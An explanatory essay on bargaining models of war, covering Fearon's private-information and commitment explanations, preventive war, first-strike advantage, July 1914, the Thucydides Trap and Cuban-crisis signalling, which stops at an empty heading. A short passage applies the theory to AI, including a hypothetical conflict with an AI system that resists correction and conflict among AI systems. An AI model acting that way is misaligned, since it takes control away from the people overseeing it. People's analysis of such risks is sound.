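# What game theory and history show about the causes of conflict, and whether it holds for conflicts involving AI

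## The puzzle of costly conflict and the bargaining model

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Since about 1960, economists and political scientists have used it to ask why conflicts break out. They usually start from the puzzle that fighting is a wasteful way to settle a dispute. A war kills people, destroys property and uses up money, so the two sides have less to divide at the end than they had at the start. They could have agreed beforehand to whatever division the war produced and kept what the fighting destroyed. Historians can usually tell what each side wanted, but it is harder to explain why the two sides did not find a settlement they both preferred to war.

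*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gave the puzzle the form that most political scientists now use. Fearon set aside two familiar answers, that leaders are irrational and that the harm from the wars they order falls on other people, and asked whether two states with rational leaders could still end up fighting. He found that many of the usual explanations do not answer this question. The lack of a world government to stop states from using force does not explain why they would choose war when a less destructive option is available. Expecting to gain more from a war than it would lose explains why a state preferred war to doing nothing, but not why it preferred war to a deal.

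### The model in numbers

Two states, A and B, dispute a good of size 1, such as a stretch of territory. A settlement gives A a share x and B the remaining 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole good with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, in the same units as the good. These costs are relative to what is at stake, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cost even if war would do it little damage. A state with a low cost has high resolve, meaning it will bear a lot rather than give way.

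A expects p − cA from a war on average, so it does better with any settlement that gives it more. B expects 1 − p − cB, so it does better with any settlement in which A's share is below p + cB. Both therefore do better than war with any x between p − cA and p + cB, an interval called the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, except where it is cut off at 0 or 1. The range exists as long as fighting costs something.

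Suppose the sides are evenly matched, with p = 0.5, and a war would cost each of them 0.1. Each expects 0.4 from fighting. A will accept any share above 0.4 and B will let A have anything below 0.6, so the range runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If A were much stronger, with p = 0.8, the range would run from 0.7 to 0.9. B would get a worse deal, but still one it preferred to war. An unequal balance of power therefore does not explain war by itself.

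If the two sides disagree about the odds, they may see no settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose war costs each side 0.1, and A believes its chance of winning is 0.7 while B believes A's chance is only 0.4. A expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and refuses anything less. B would rather fight than concede more than 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so no settlement is acceptable to both. In general, this happens when the gap between the two estimates is larger than the combined costs of war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined costs are 0.2. If the estimates were 0.55 and 0.45, the sides could still settle anywhere between 0.45 and 0.55.

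There is only one true probability, whatever the two governments believe. If it is 0.5, the settlements between 0.4 and 0.6 are still good for both sides, and at least one government is mistaken in refusing them. To explain why they disagree, Fearon relied on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, either one knows something the other does not, or at least one has reasoned badly.

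### Fearon's three explanations

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot check. It does not by itself explain a war, because both sides would gain by sharing what they know and settling. But each also wants a good bargain, and this stops them from sharing honestly. A weak state has a reason to claim that it is strong, so its rival discounts the claim even when it is true. A strong state may have reason to keep its plans secret, since an enemy who knows them can prepare.

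Fearon illustrated this with the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and they made no real concessions over Korea or Manchuria in the negotiations of 1903. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The two sides' estimates of their chances of winning added up to well over 100 percent. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and its leaders knew how far a decade of reforms had improved their own largely untested army. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its troops, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made a Japanese victory less likely.

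Fearon was unsure how much this mechanism explains. If secrets about military strength often mattered, a rational leader who met unexpected firmness would sometimes conclude that the enemy was stronger than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He allowed that errors of judgement might explain more of the disagreements about strength than secrets do. Uncertainty about resolve is better supported in his account, and it can cause a war even when both sides agree on p.

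Fearon's second explanation, the commitment problem, applies even when neither side has secrets. A deal that both sides prefer to fighting can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it, and no court or police force can hold that side to its word. A state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it won't demand more later, and when a surprise attack brings a large advantage, neither side can guarantee that it won't attack first. The problem can also arise when the thing in dispute would itself make one side stronger. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, as he had just done in the Baltic states. In Fearon's reading, both governments clearly wished to avoid the war that followed. He added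 in a footnote that this version of the problem arises only if even the smallest possible transfer of land causes a large, sudden change in the military odds. Otherwise the two sides could trade land in small steps and adjust the balance as they went.

The remaining explanation is that some stakes cannot be divided. Only one prince can sit on a throne, for example. If the bargaining range runs from 0.4 to 0.6 but the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, no possible outcome falls within the range. Fearon thought this explanation was logically sound but rarely important, because states can add money or other concessions to a deal, as when the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska. They could also take turns or draw lots. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Fearon suspected that when states do not use such solutions, it is usually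 because of domestic politics.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that indivisibility is not a separate explanation. A war over an indivisible object is already a lottery, in which each side wins the whole object with some probability but both suffer losses from fighting. Both would do better to hold the same lottery without the war. In the example above, fighting over an object that cannot be split is worth 0.4 to each side, and tossing a coin for it is worth 0.5. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still start a war worth 0.4 to it, so the winner cannot count on keeping the object unless something binds the loser to the result. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. In his view, there are two rationalist explanations of war, private information and commitment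 problems. The argument seems logically right, but it doesn't explain why some governments think it would be wrong to let a lottery decide who gets a holy place or a province.

Powell also thought that researchers had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. In the simple model, two sides who know everything about each other never fight, because the side facing a demand always prefers to meet it. If A holds 0.2 of the good and could expect 0.4 from a war, B can raise A's share to 0.4 and keep 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 B would expect from fighting. A private-information account of 1939 would be that Britain went to war because it did not know how much Hitler wanted and offered too little. Powell found that reading bizarre. British leaders became surer of Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, and the surer they became, the less willing they were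 to satisfy him. Long civil wars raise a similar doubt, since after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do.

*The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) argues that how a war ends can depend on what caused it. When the cause is private information about strength, fighting reveals who is stronger, and the sides can then settle if they are able to keep agreements. When no agreement would hold, the war may go on until one side wins or the costs become overwhelming for everyone.

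Neither mechanism lets us predict a particular war. States always have secrets and lack a common enforcer, yet they are usually at peace. Fearon conceded this but replied that we have to know the mechanisms before we can ask what triggers them. *War Is in the Error Term*, an article on Fearon's conditions, goes further, arguing that they are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular crisis ends in war is close to random.

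### Equilibrium and three small games

Game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategy for each player such that no player could do better by changing only their own. Myerson (2009) explains in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that if everyone believed a prediction that was not an equilibrium, at least one player would have reason to do something else, and the prediction would fail. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and a game can have several.

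Three games with two players and two choices come up often in writing about conflict. The payoffs below are from Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), and higher numbers are better.

| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 each | −3 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | −2 each |
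| Stag Hunt | 3 each | 0 for the cooperator, 2 for the defector | 1 each |
| Chicken | 0 each | −1 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector | −10 each |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Defecting yields 0 rather than −1 if the other cooperates, and −2 rather than −3 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, though it leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation would. Arms races are the standard example. Both countries would be better off if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds weapons. An enforceable contract would solve the problem, which makes this game the simplest model of a commitment problem.

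In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Cooperation is an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to cooperate wants to do the same. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because nobody wants to wait for the stag alone. The obstacle to cooperation is mistrust, and Fearon doubted that mistrust could cause a war between two states, since they could simply talk to each other. Myerson is less confident that players will end up cooperating. He imagines two islands whose inhabitants play the same game, one with a habit of trust and the other with a habit of suspicion. On the suspicious island, anyone who acts trustingly only lowers his own payoff, and it would take someone with authority to change what everybody expects. But his islanders are a whole population with settled customs, and two governments that can talk directly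 are better placed to agree.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and cooperating means swerving. Each wants the other to swerve, and a crash is by far the worst result. The game has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. In the third, both choose at random, and with the payoffs in the table, each goes straight one time in ten, so they crash on average once in a hundred games. A driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel, because the other must then swerve to avoid a crash, but if both do this at the same time, they crash.

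All three games leave out most of what happens in a real crisis. Their players cannot negotiate, divide the stakes or hide what they want.

### What the model takes for granted

Fearon's result that a bargaining range exists rests on three assumptions. First, the good in dispute is divisible. Second, there is a true probability that each side would win, and both sides know that it exists. Third, neither side is a gambler who would prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. Fearon thought that few leaders have been such gamblers, with Hitler as a possible exception. Powell's lottery argument relaxes the third assumption, because even a gambler would prefer a lottery with the same odds as the war but without its costs.

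The model also has exactly two parties, each of which makes decisions as a unit. Real states contain leaders, armies and voters, and a leader who escapes the costs of a war may start one that is bad for the country. Jackson and Morelli therefore added leaders' interests and conflicts among more than two parties to the list of reasons why bargaining fails. If any two of three claimants can overpower the third, two of them can gain by abandoning an equal split and sharing everything between themselves. The one left out can then offer one of those two a slightly better deal, and so on without end. Jackson and Morelli suggest that the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians is like this, because each side consists of many factions and some group can usually derail a settlement.

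Jackson and Morelli call an action rational if it maximizes the expected payoff of the person taking it, given that person's beliefs. The beliefs may be wrong and the aims need not be material, so a war for religious ends can qualify. Fearon's standard is stricter because it also requires people with the same information to agree. If both governments had read the same intelligence reports, the disagreement between 0.7 and 0.4 could still be rational by Jackson and Morelli's definition, but not by Fearon's.

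### From Clausewitz to AI

The idea that war is a kind of negotiation is older than the mathematical models of it. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer Clausewitz defined war as a large-scale duel, which is not a negotiation, but he also reasoned that when the motives are slight, a poor chance of winning may be enough to make one side give way before its army is destroyed. The political scientist Slantchev warns against equating the modern view with Clausewitz's.

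In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) wrote that "most conflict situations are essentially bargaining situations", in which each side's success depends on what the other decides to do. He argued that enemies nearly always share an interest in avoiding the worst outcomes, and that only a war of extermination would be a case of pure opposition. A successful strike by workers, for example, may be one that never takes place. This was less obvious then than it sounds now. John Strachey, a former British defence minister, told Schelling that before reading the book he had thought of conflict and common interest as separable. According to Myerson, the book also changed game theory. Much of the work of the 1950s had assumed that players could bind themselves to agreements, and Schelling's questions about threats and promises helped lead Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten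 to study games in which players cannot.

Fearon's article turned this way of thinking into a test for any explanation of war, and Powell narrowed the list of explanations that pass. Other researchers have applied the model to what happens after fighting starts. *Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter, 2003) describes how the model treats the beginning, conduct and end of a war as one continuous bargaining process.

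Clifton's research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, applied the theory to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton adopted Fearon's explanations and Powell's doubts about indivisibility, and proposed a technical version of Powell's lottery. Two countries that trust the same war simulator could avoid war by letting one run of it decide who gets a territory, provided the loser accepts the result.

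Conflicts involving AI differ in who the parties are. In the most familiar kind, the parties are states, as in Fearon's article, and they compete over AI as a source of future power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's two main causes of war to this case. It argues that both, and especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

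A conflict between humans and an AI system would be stranger. It would set a company, a government or humanity at large against a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and resists correction. The model can describe such a conflict only if the system has some chance of winning, something to lose by fighting, and a share of the stakes that it could hold and that people would let it keep.

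Clifton's main concern is conflict between AI systems. He expects these systems to differ from states in how well they can make binding commitments, alter themselves or build successors, and predict one another's behaviour. Those abilities directly affect private information and commitment, and they could help or harm, since a system that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. He also cautions that trained systems may follow a mix of rules of thumb that no neat set of preferences describes. The same failures could also occur among people who use narrow but powerful AI tools.

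## Europe in July 1914: shifting power and the advantage of striking first

Political scientists who write about commitment problems discuss the outbreak of the First World War more than any other case. Germany expected Russia to become much stronger within a few years, and the continental armies had war plans that rewarded speed. Either could have made a peaceful settlement hard to keep.

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary. The Austrian government blamed Serbia and wanted to crush it. Because Russia was likely to protect the Serbs, Austria first asked for German support, and Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, promised it in early July. Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Russia began preliminary military measures on 25–26 July and on 30 July ordered full mobilisation,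 which meant calling up its reservists and moving them to the frontiers by rail. Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France, Russia's ally, two days later. Britain joined the war on 4 August, after German troops entered Belgium.

Russia had adopted a programme to greatly enlarge its army by about 1917, and French loans were paying for railways to carry Russian troops west. Both threatened the German war plan, which relied on Russia being slow to mobilise. Most of the German army was to march through Belgium, defeat France in about six weeks and then turn east. Moltke, the German chief of staff, reportedly told the foreign secretary in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish rearming in two or three years and that Germany should fight while it could still win. Van Evera (1984) reports in *The Cult of the Offensive* that Bethmann wondered whether to plant trees on his estate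 near Berlin, since the Russians would be there in a few years anyway.

### A declining power with two periods to consider

A preventive war is a war started by a side that expects to be weaker later. To see when such a war makes sense, suppose two sides dispute a good that is available in each of two periods, like the yearly revenue of a province. One side is declining and the other is rising. If they fight in period 1, the winner takes the good in both periods.

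Let p1 be the decliner's chance of winning now and p2 its chance in period 2. Leaving costs aside, fighting now is worth 2·p1 to the decliner. If it waits, the rising side will offer it only p2 in period 2, because that is all it could then get by fighting. In period 1, the rising side can give it at most the whole good, worth 1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 to the decliner, so it attacks if 2·p1 > 1 + p2, or equivalently if p2 < 2·p1 − 1.

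If p1 is 0.8, the threshold is 0.6, and fighting now is worth 1.6 to the decliner. If its chance falls only to 0.7, peace can be worth up to 1.7, so the rising side can keep the peace by handing over at least 0.9 of the good in period 1. If its chance falls to 0.2, peace is worth at most 1.2, so the decliner attacks.

Costs do not change this condition, as long as a war would cost the decliner the same in either period. A cost of 0.1 lowers the value of fighting now from 1.6 to 1.5, but it also lowers what the rising side must offer later from 0.2 to 0.1. Costs do mean that war leaves both sides worse off than a deal could. If war costs each side 0.1, the decliner expects 1.5 from fighting and the rising side expects 0.3. Giving the decliner 0.8 of the good in each period would leave them with 1.6 and 0.4. Both prefer this deal, but both know that in period 2 the rising side could cut the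 decliner's share from 0.8 to 0.1.

As Fearon stressed, the declining power in this model fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. A stronger Russia might never have invaded Germany or Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Austria feared for the loyalty of its own Slavs. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thought such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Russia could also have slowed its rearmament, but that would have left it exposed to the two powers it was trying to reassure.

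### Why speed matters

By waiting, the decliner gives up the difference between what it could win now and what it could win later. When its chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.2, that difference is 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, and the rising side can offer only 1 to make up for it. A slower shift gives the rising side more time to compensate the decliner. A government that looks one period ahead would fight to avoid a fall from 0.8 to 0.2 at once, but it would accept a fall from 0.8 to 0.7, then to 0.5 and then to 0.2, because the loss at each step is less than 1. A government that looks further ahead adds up the later losses and may fight at the start. How slow the shift must be to avoid war therefore depends on how much leaders care about the distant future.

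Powell analysed a version without a final period, in which a war destroys a fraction d of the good and the decliner makes the offers, and so keeps whatever is saved by avoiding war. If both sides care almost as much about the future as about the present, a single drop in the decliner's chance of winning leads to war if it exceeds d/(1 − d). If a war would destroy a fifth of the good, the drop has to be more than 0.25. This is a special case of a more general condition, that bargaining breaks down when the amount one side could secure by force rises from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is everything to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting. Powell found the same condition in other researchers' models of coups and long civil wars. It does not depend on what makes one side stronger, which could be population, railways or growing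 AI capability.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, proved a similar result that holds however the two sides negotiate. If the power shift is large enough compared with the costs of war, and both sides are patient, no series of short-term deals can keep the peace, because the rising side has to pay now but will only be rich later. It could in principle borrow from a third country and hand over the money at once, but the lender would need a way to make it repay.

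### The advantage of striking first

A commitment problem can also arise when power isn't expected to change, if attacking first improves a side's chance of winning. Suppose two sides dispute a good worth 1, whichever side attacks first wins it with probability 0.6, and war does each side damage worth 0.08. Each side can then expect 0.6 − 0.08 = 0.52 from a surprise attack, so it will attack unless it gets at least 0.52 of the good. No division is stable, because giving both sides that much would take 1.04.

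This happens whenever attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs. Here the gain is 0.2 and the costs total 0.16. If the costs were 0.12 each, any division that gave each side between 0.48 and 0.52 would be stable. Even with total costs of 0.16, both sides would do better by sharing equally than by attacking each other at the same moment, when each would have even odds and expect only 0.42. But a side that has agreed to an equal split can gain 0.02 by breaking the agreement without warning.

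Powell showed that this is the preventive-war problem in another form. A side that keeps negotiating gives the other a chance to attack first, which would cut its own chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4. Waiting therefore has the same effect as a large and sudden shift in power against it. In 2007 Slantchev and Bahar Leventoğlu accepted this point but noted that the theory explained only why such wars begin, and not how fighting could remove the problem unless one state destroyed the other. Germany survived the First World War as a state and was strong enough to start another war 21 years after it ended.

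Fearon doubted that any war has happened because a first-strike advantage left no stable division. If no division had been stable in July 1914, none would have been stable in June either, because the armies had the same weapons and railways. He thought a first-strike advantage more likely narrows the bargaining range and so makes other problems harder to solve.

One such problem is uncertainty about what the other side wants. Baliga and Sjöström consider two governments, each of which could be one of the aggressive few that would attack whatever the other did. Assume that all other governments prefer peace, but that even the most peaceful would rather strike first than be attacked. Those least reluctant to attack strike because they might be facing an aggressive government. This raises the chance of an attack, so slightly more peaceful governments strike too, and so on. With enough uncertainty,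 everyone attacks, even when aggressive governments are very rare. Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap.

In another version of the model, governments decide whether to mobilise before they decide whether to attack. A government that has not mobilised cannot attack, so holding back is a believable sign of peaceful intent. If aggressive governments are rare enough, the most peaceful ones can risk holding back. But two moderately peaceful governments may both mobilise as a precaution, take each other's mobilisation as a sign of hostility, and go to war. Many people have described July 1914 roughly this way.

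### Van Evera and the cult of the offensive

According to Van Evera, Europeans before 1914 believed that attackers had the advantage, although machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defence. The French general Foch claimed to prove mathematically that faster-firing guns favoured the attack. If 2,000 men attacked 1,000 and each man fired once a minute, the attackers would fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If each fired ten times a minute, they would fire 10,000 more. Foch did not account for defenders shooting from trenches at men crossing open ground.

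In Van Evera's account, this belief made conquest look easy and the consequences of weakness look severe. It also links the two models, because people who think a small advantage in numbers decides wars will expect a given increase in Russian troops to hurt Germany's chances more, and a few days' lead in mobilising to help more. Joffre, the French chief of staff, warned his government that once German preparations had begun, France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. Conrad, his Austrian counterpart, thought every day was of great importance.

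Van Evera also points out that governments took some of their first military steps in secret, which suggests they believed they could gain a useful head start without being noticed. He admits that direct evidence of motives is scarce and that he often infers them from circumstances. Some of his quotations come from generals and publicists writing to inspire readers, so their praise of the attack may not reflect an estimate of the odds in a war.

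Much of the material also concerns the belief that wars would be short and decisive, which is different from the belief that striking first gives an advantage. Fearon pointed out that if weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, war becomes more frightening for a government that mainly wants to survive, and the bargaining range may grow. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), he tested the general claim that offensive advantages cause war against the record of European wars and found the support "decidedly mixed". In the claim's favour, peace among the major powers has coincided with nuclear weapons, and states that share a border have fought each other much more often than states that do not.

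### Mobilisation and choice

Trachtenberg (1990), in *The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914*, disputed the idea that the war plans dragged Europe into a war its governments had not chosen. Russia's leaders understood that full mobilisation would probably lead to war with Germany, and they ordered it after concluding that war was coming anyway. Trachtenberg also did not find that the generals had taken the decision away from the civilians. A government that thinks war is certain wants to mobilise early, but this cannot explain why it came to think war was certain.

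Germany's behaviour in the last days of July supports him. Bethmann preferred to let Russia mobilise first so that it would look like the aggressor, which would lead the German Social Democrats to back the war and might keep Britain out. If the German government had believed that a day's delay would decide the war, it would not have waited. In the model's terms, the political damage from attacking first offset much of the military gain. The advantage of speed probably shaped the final two or three days of the crisis, after Austria had already declared war on Serbia with German support.

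### Decline as a motive

German leaders' fear of decline is better documented, and it began before the crisis. But Russia was at its weakest in 1905, after its defeat by Japan and in the middle of a revolution, and its recovery was predictable. Germany probably had a better chance of winning a war in the east then than at any later time before 1914. Anyone who attributes the war to fear of decline alone has to explain why Germany did not attack in 1905.

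Levy (1990), in *Preferences, Constraints, and Choices in July 1914*, examined which outcomes each government preferred. He found that German leaders hoped at the start for a local war in which Austria defeated Serbia while Russia stood aside. They were willing to risk a continental war but did not want a world war that included Britain, and their hope that Britain would stay neutral strongly influenced their choices. In Levy's view, fear of decline rarely causes a war by itself. It made German leaders more willing to take a risk, and they then misjudged how large the risk was.

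Part of that misjudgement fits Fearon's account of private information. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military action against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. On 18 July the German foreign secretary had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Bethmann hid how strongly Germany was backing Austria. This may be why Grey, the British foreign secretary, did not give Berlin a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was already difficult for Germany and Austria to back down.

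Private information does not explain why some German officers wrongly expected to beat France in four weeks, because anyone could have studied the relevant facts in reports of recent wars. By Fearon's strict standard, the officers made an error of reasoning. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), the historian Christopher Clark emphasises that governments were so divided and opaque that ministers often could not tell who was making policy in another capital, or even in their own.

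The historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany wanted to expand and used the crisis to do it. If he was right, the talk of decline was partly an excuse. Van Evera accepts that security was sometimes a pretext. He quotes Kiderlen-Wächter, who ran the German foreign office, admitting in 1910 that no other country would start a war if Germany did not. Other historians believe that conservative elites wanted success abroad to protect their position at home.

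Powell gives a model that would fit the domestic version of this argument. Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of what is in dispute. If its leaders had no rivals at home, they would accept any settlement worth more than 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the enemy would concede up to 0.64. But suppose whoever governs keeps 80 percent of what the state has and the opposition gets the rest. If the current leaders have a 0.5 chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 0.9 chance after a victory, a settlement has to be worth about 0.8 before they prefer it to war. The enemy will not concede that much, so the two sides fight. The opposition could prevent this by promising to treat the leaders well if it took power, but it cannot bind itself to that promise. The example shows that such a war is possible, but not that the Kaiser's circle reasoned this way, and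 historians disagree about how much domestic fears influenced the decisions of July.

### Allison and the "Thucydides Trap"

The idea that a rising power and a frightened rival tend to fight is much older than the study of 1914. Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the Peloponnesian War (431–404 BC), thought that the war's truest cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear it created in Sparta. He describes how Athens made a defensive alliance in 433 BC with Corcyra, now Corfu, which had one of the three largest navies in Greece. The alliance resembled a sudden power shift because it brought that fleet to the Athenian side and kept it from Corinth, Sparta's ally.

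The fleet, like the islands Stalin wanted from Finland in 1939, was itself a source of military power, so transferring it could lead to war if that shifted the odds far enough at once. Nobody knows whether it did. The modern historian Donald Kagan rejected Thucydides's larger claim, arguing that Athenian power had not been growing in the years before the crisis and that statesmen on several sides blundered into a war they could have avoided.

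Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, made the phrase "Thucydides Trap" famous as a warning about China and the United States. In *Destined for War* (2017), he counted 16 cases in the last 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and found that 12 ended in war. The four exceptions were Spain's rise to rival Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the American rise past Britain, the Cold War, and the growth of German influence in Europe since 1990.

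Critics have questioned how Allison chose and coded these cases. Joseph Nye, another political scientist, objected that it is unclear what counts as a case. Britain let Prussia create a powerful German empire in 1871 and fought that empire in 1914, which could count as one case of war, or as one case of peace and then one of war. With only 16 cases, a few such decisions greatly change the proportion that ended in war. A researcher who looks for famous rivalries will also tend to miss power shifts that passed quietly.

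Allison's categories also do not match those of the bargaining model. He codes Germany before 1914 as the rising power and Britain as the ruling one, but the German leaders who wanted war feared Russia, and Germany was declining relative to Russia. He also codes Japan as rising against the United States before 1941, but Japan attacked when an American oil embargo and a huge American shipbuilding programme were about to weaken it. Both wars may support the theory of preventive war, but they do not show that a ruling power fights to stop a challenger from overtaking it.

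In theory, the risk of conflict can rise and then fall as a rising power catches up. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) models two sides that can challenge each other's hold on a territory. As the weaker side grows stronger, it becomes more willing to make a challenge, while the established power becomes less willing. If the established power is much stronger at first, the risk of conflict rises as its rival begins to grow, then falls once the rival is strong enough to make the established power cautious.

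### Britain and the United States

The American economy overtook Britain's in the late nineteenth century, and the two countries had plenty to quarrel about. In 1895 President Cleveland insisted that Britain submit to arbitration over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain agreed, and in 1899 the arbitrators gave it most of the disputed land. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal role in any canal across Central America. Two years later a British judge sided with the Americans over the border between Alaska and Canada. Britain also reduced its naval forces in the region.

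By this time Britain had little to gain from a preventive war. In the two-period model, a declining state whose present chance of winning, p1, is below one half never attacks, because 2·p1 − 1 is then negative. Britain had the stronger navy, but it could not have conquered the United States or stopped its economy from growing, and Canada was open to invasion. The Americans wanted predominance in their own hemisphere, which Britain could concede without making itself easier to invade. An ocean separated the two countries, so neither could gain much from a surprise attack. None of these conditions held for Germany in 1914. It shared a long land border with Russia and believed that it could still win.

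Britain had a better opportunity during the American Civil War of 1861–65, when it might have split its future rival in two by helping the Confederacy. The cabinet discussed offering mediation in the autumn of 1862 but decided against it. A war with the Union would have put Canada and valuable trade at risk, and many British voters hated slavery. Those reasons may be enough to explain the decision.

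The historian Kori Schake offers another explanation in *Safe Passage* (2017). She argues that as Britain became more democratic and the United States more imperial, they came to see each other as unusually alike, which made American power easier for the British to accept. Her explanation and the strategic one both fit the peaceful outcome, but hers depends on a feeling of kinship between two particular peoples, which is much less common than an ocean between rivals or the prospect of heavy losses in a war.

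## The Cuban missile crisis: hidden resolve, signals and risk

In July 1914 Russia could not convince Germany that it would fight for Serbia. The United States and the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty in October 1962, when the Americans discovered that the Soviets were secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Neither government knew how much the other would risk over the missiles. They settled the crisis after thirteen days, and game theorists still use it to study how a government can convince a rival of its resolve.

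### Why a rational side may risk war

Suppose A and B dispute a good of size 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost A 0.1. A does not know what war would cost B. There is a 0.4 chance that B is tough, with a cost of 0.1, and a 0.6 chance that B is soft, with a cost of 0.4. A makes one demand, and B must either accept it or fight.

A tough B will concede up to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, and a soft B up to 0.9. If A demands 0.6, both types accept. If A demands 0.9, a soft B accepts but a tough B fights, and A can expect only 0.4 from the war. On average, demanding 0.9 gives A 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.7, which is more than the 0.6 it would be sure to get from the smaller demand. A therefore demands 0.9, and war follows 40 percent of the time, even though both sides agree on the military odds.

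Baliga and Sjöström call this a risk-reward trade-off. With these numbers, the gamble is worth taking as long as the chance that B is soft is above 0.4. It is no longer worth taking if A would lose more than 0.35 from war.

The result also depends on A being unable to return with a smaller demand. Once B has refused, A knows that B is tough, and A would rather settle for 0.5 than fight. But if B expected a second offer, a soft B would refuse the first one too. A therefore has to commit itself to fighting, for example by occupying the disputed territory so that retreat would be humiliating. Fearon modelled the demand as a grab that the other side can reverse only by going to war. A larger grab gains A more if B gives way, but it also makes war more likely.

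B cannot solve the problem by announcing that it is tough. If A believed the announcement and cut its demand from 0.9 to 0.6, a soft B would make the same announcement to keep 0.4 instead of 0.1. A therefore learns nothing from B's words and demands 0.9 whatever B says.

### What a mediator can do

In this example, a mediator could prevent war by proposing an equal split. War is worth 0.4 to A, 0.4 to a tough B and 0.1 to a soft B, so all would prefer half. The mediator needs to know only the military odds, not B's cost of war. But A expects 0.7 from making its own demand, so if it can move first, it has a reason to refuse mediation.

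Mediation is harder when no single settlement would be acceptable to both sides whatever each side privately knows. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a related result for a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an object is worth to them. If it is uncertain which of them values it more, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever both could gain, unless an outsider contributes money.

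Suppose an object is worth 20 dollars to the seller and 60 to the buyer, but each knows only that the other's value lies between 0 and 100. If the seller claims it is worth 50 and the buyer claims 40, they lose a sale that would have benefited both. A mediator could remove the temptation to lie by charging the buyer whatever the seller says the object is worth and paying the seller whatever the buyer says, because neither could then improve their own price by lying. But the buyer would pay 20 and the seller would receive 60, so somebody would have to supply the other 40. Without that subsidy, some worthwhile sales must fail. If all values between 0 and 100 are equally likely, the best procedure completes a sale only when the object is worth at least 25 dollars more to the buyer than to the seller.

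A similar result holds for war when military strength is private. Suppose there is a 0.25 chance that B is strong and would win with probability 0.8. Otherwise B is weak and would win with probability 0.2. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, so a strong B will not accept less than 0.7. If the mediator gave 0.7 to any B that claimed to be strong, a weak B would claim it too. A would then get 0.3, but it could expect 0.55 from attacking.

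With these numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's formula implies that every possible procedure leaves at least a 16 percent chance of war. To get the risk that low, the mediator has to make it dangerous for B to claim strength. If B admits to being weak, it gets 0.325 for certain. If B claims to be strong, it gets 0.7 with probability 0.375, and otherwise the talks fail and the sides fight. The mediator wouldn't need to create this danger if B could prove its strength, which is one reason for the interest in AI programs that can read each other's code.

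### Signals that a bluffer would not send

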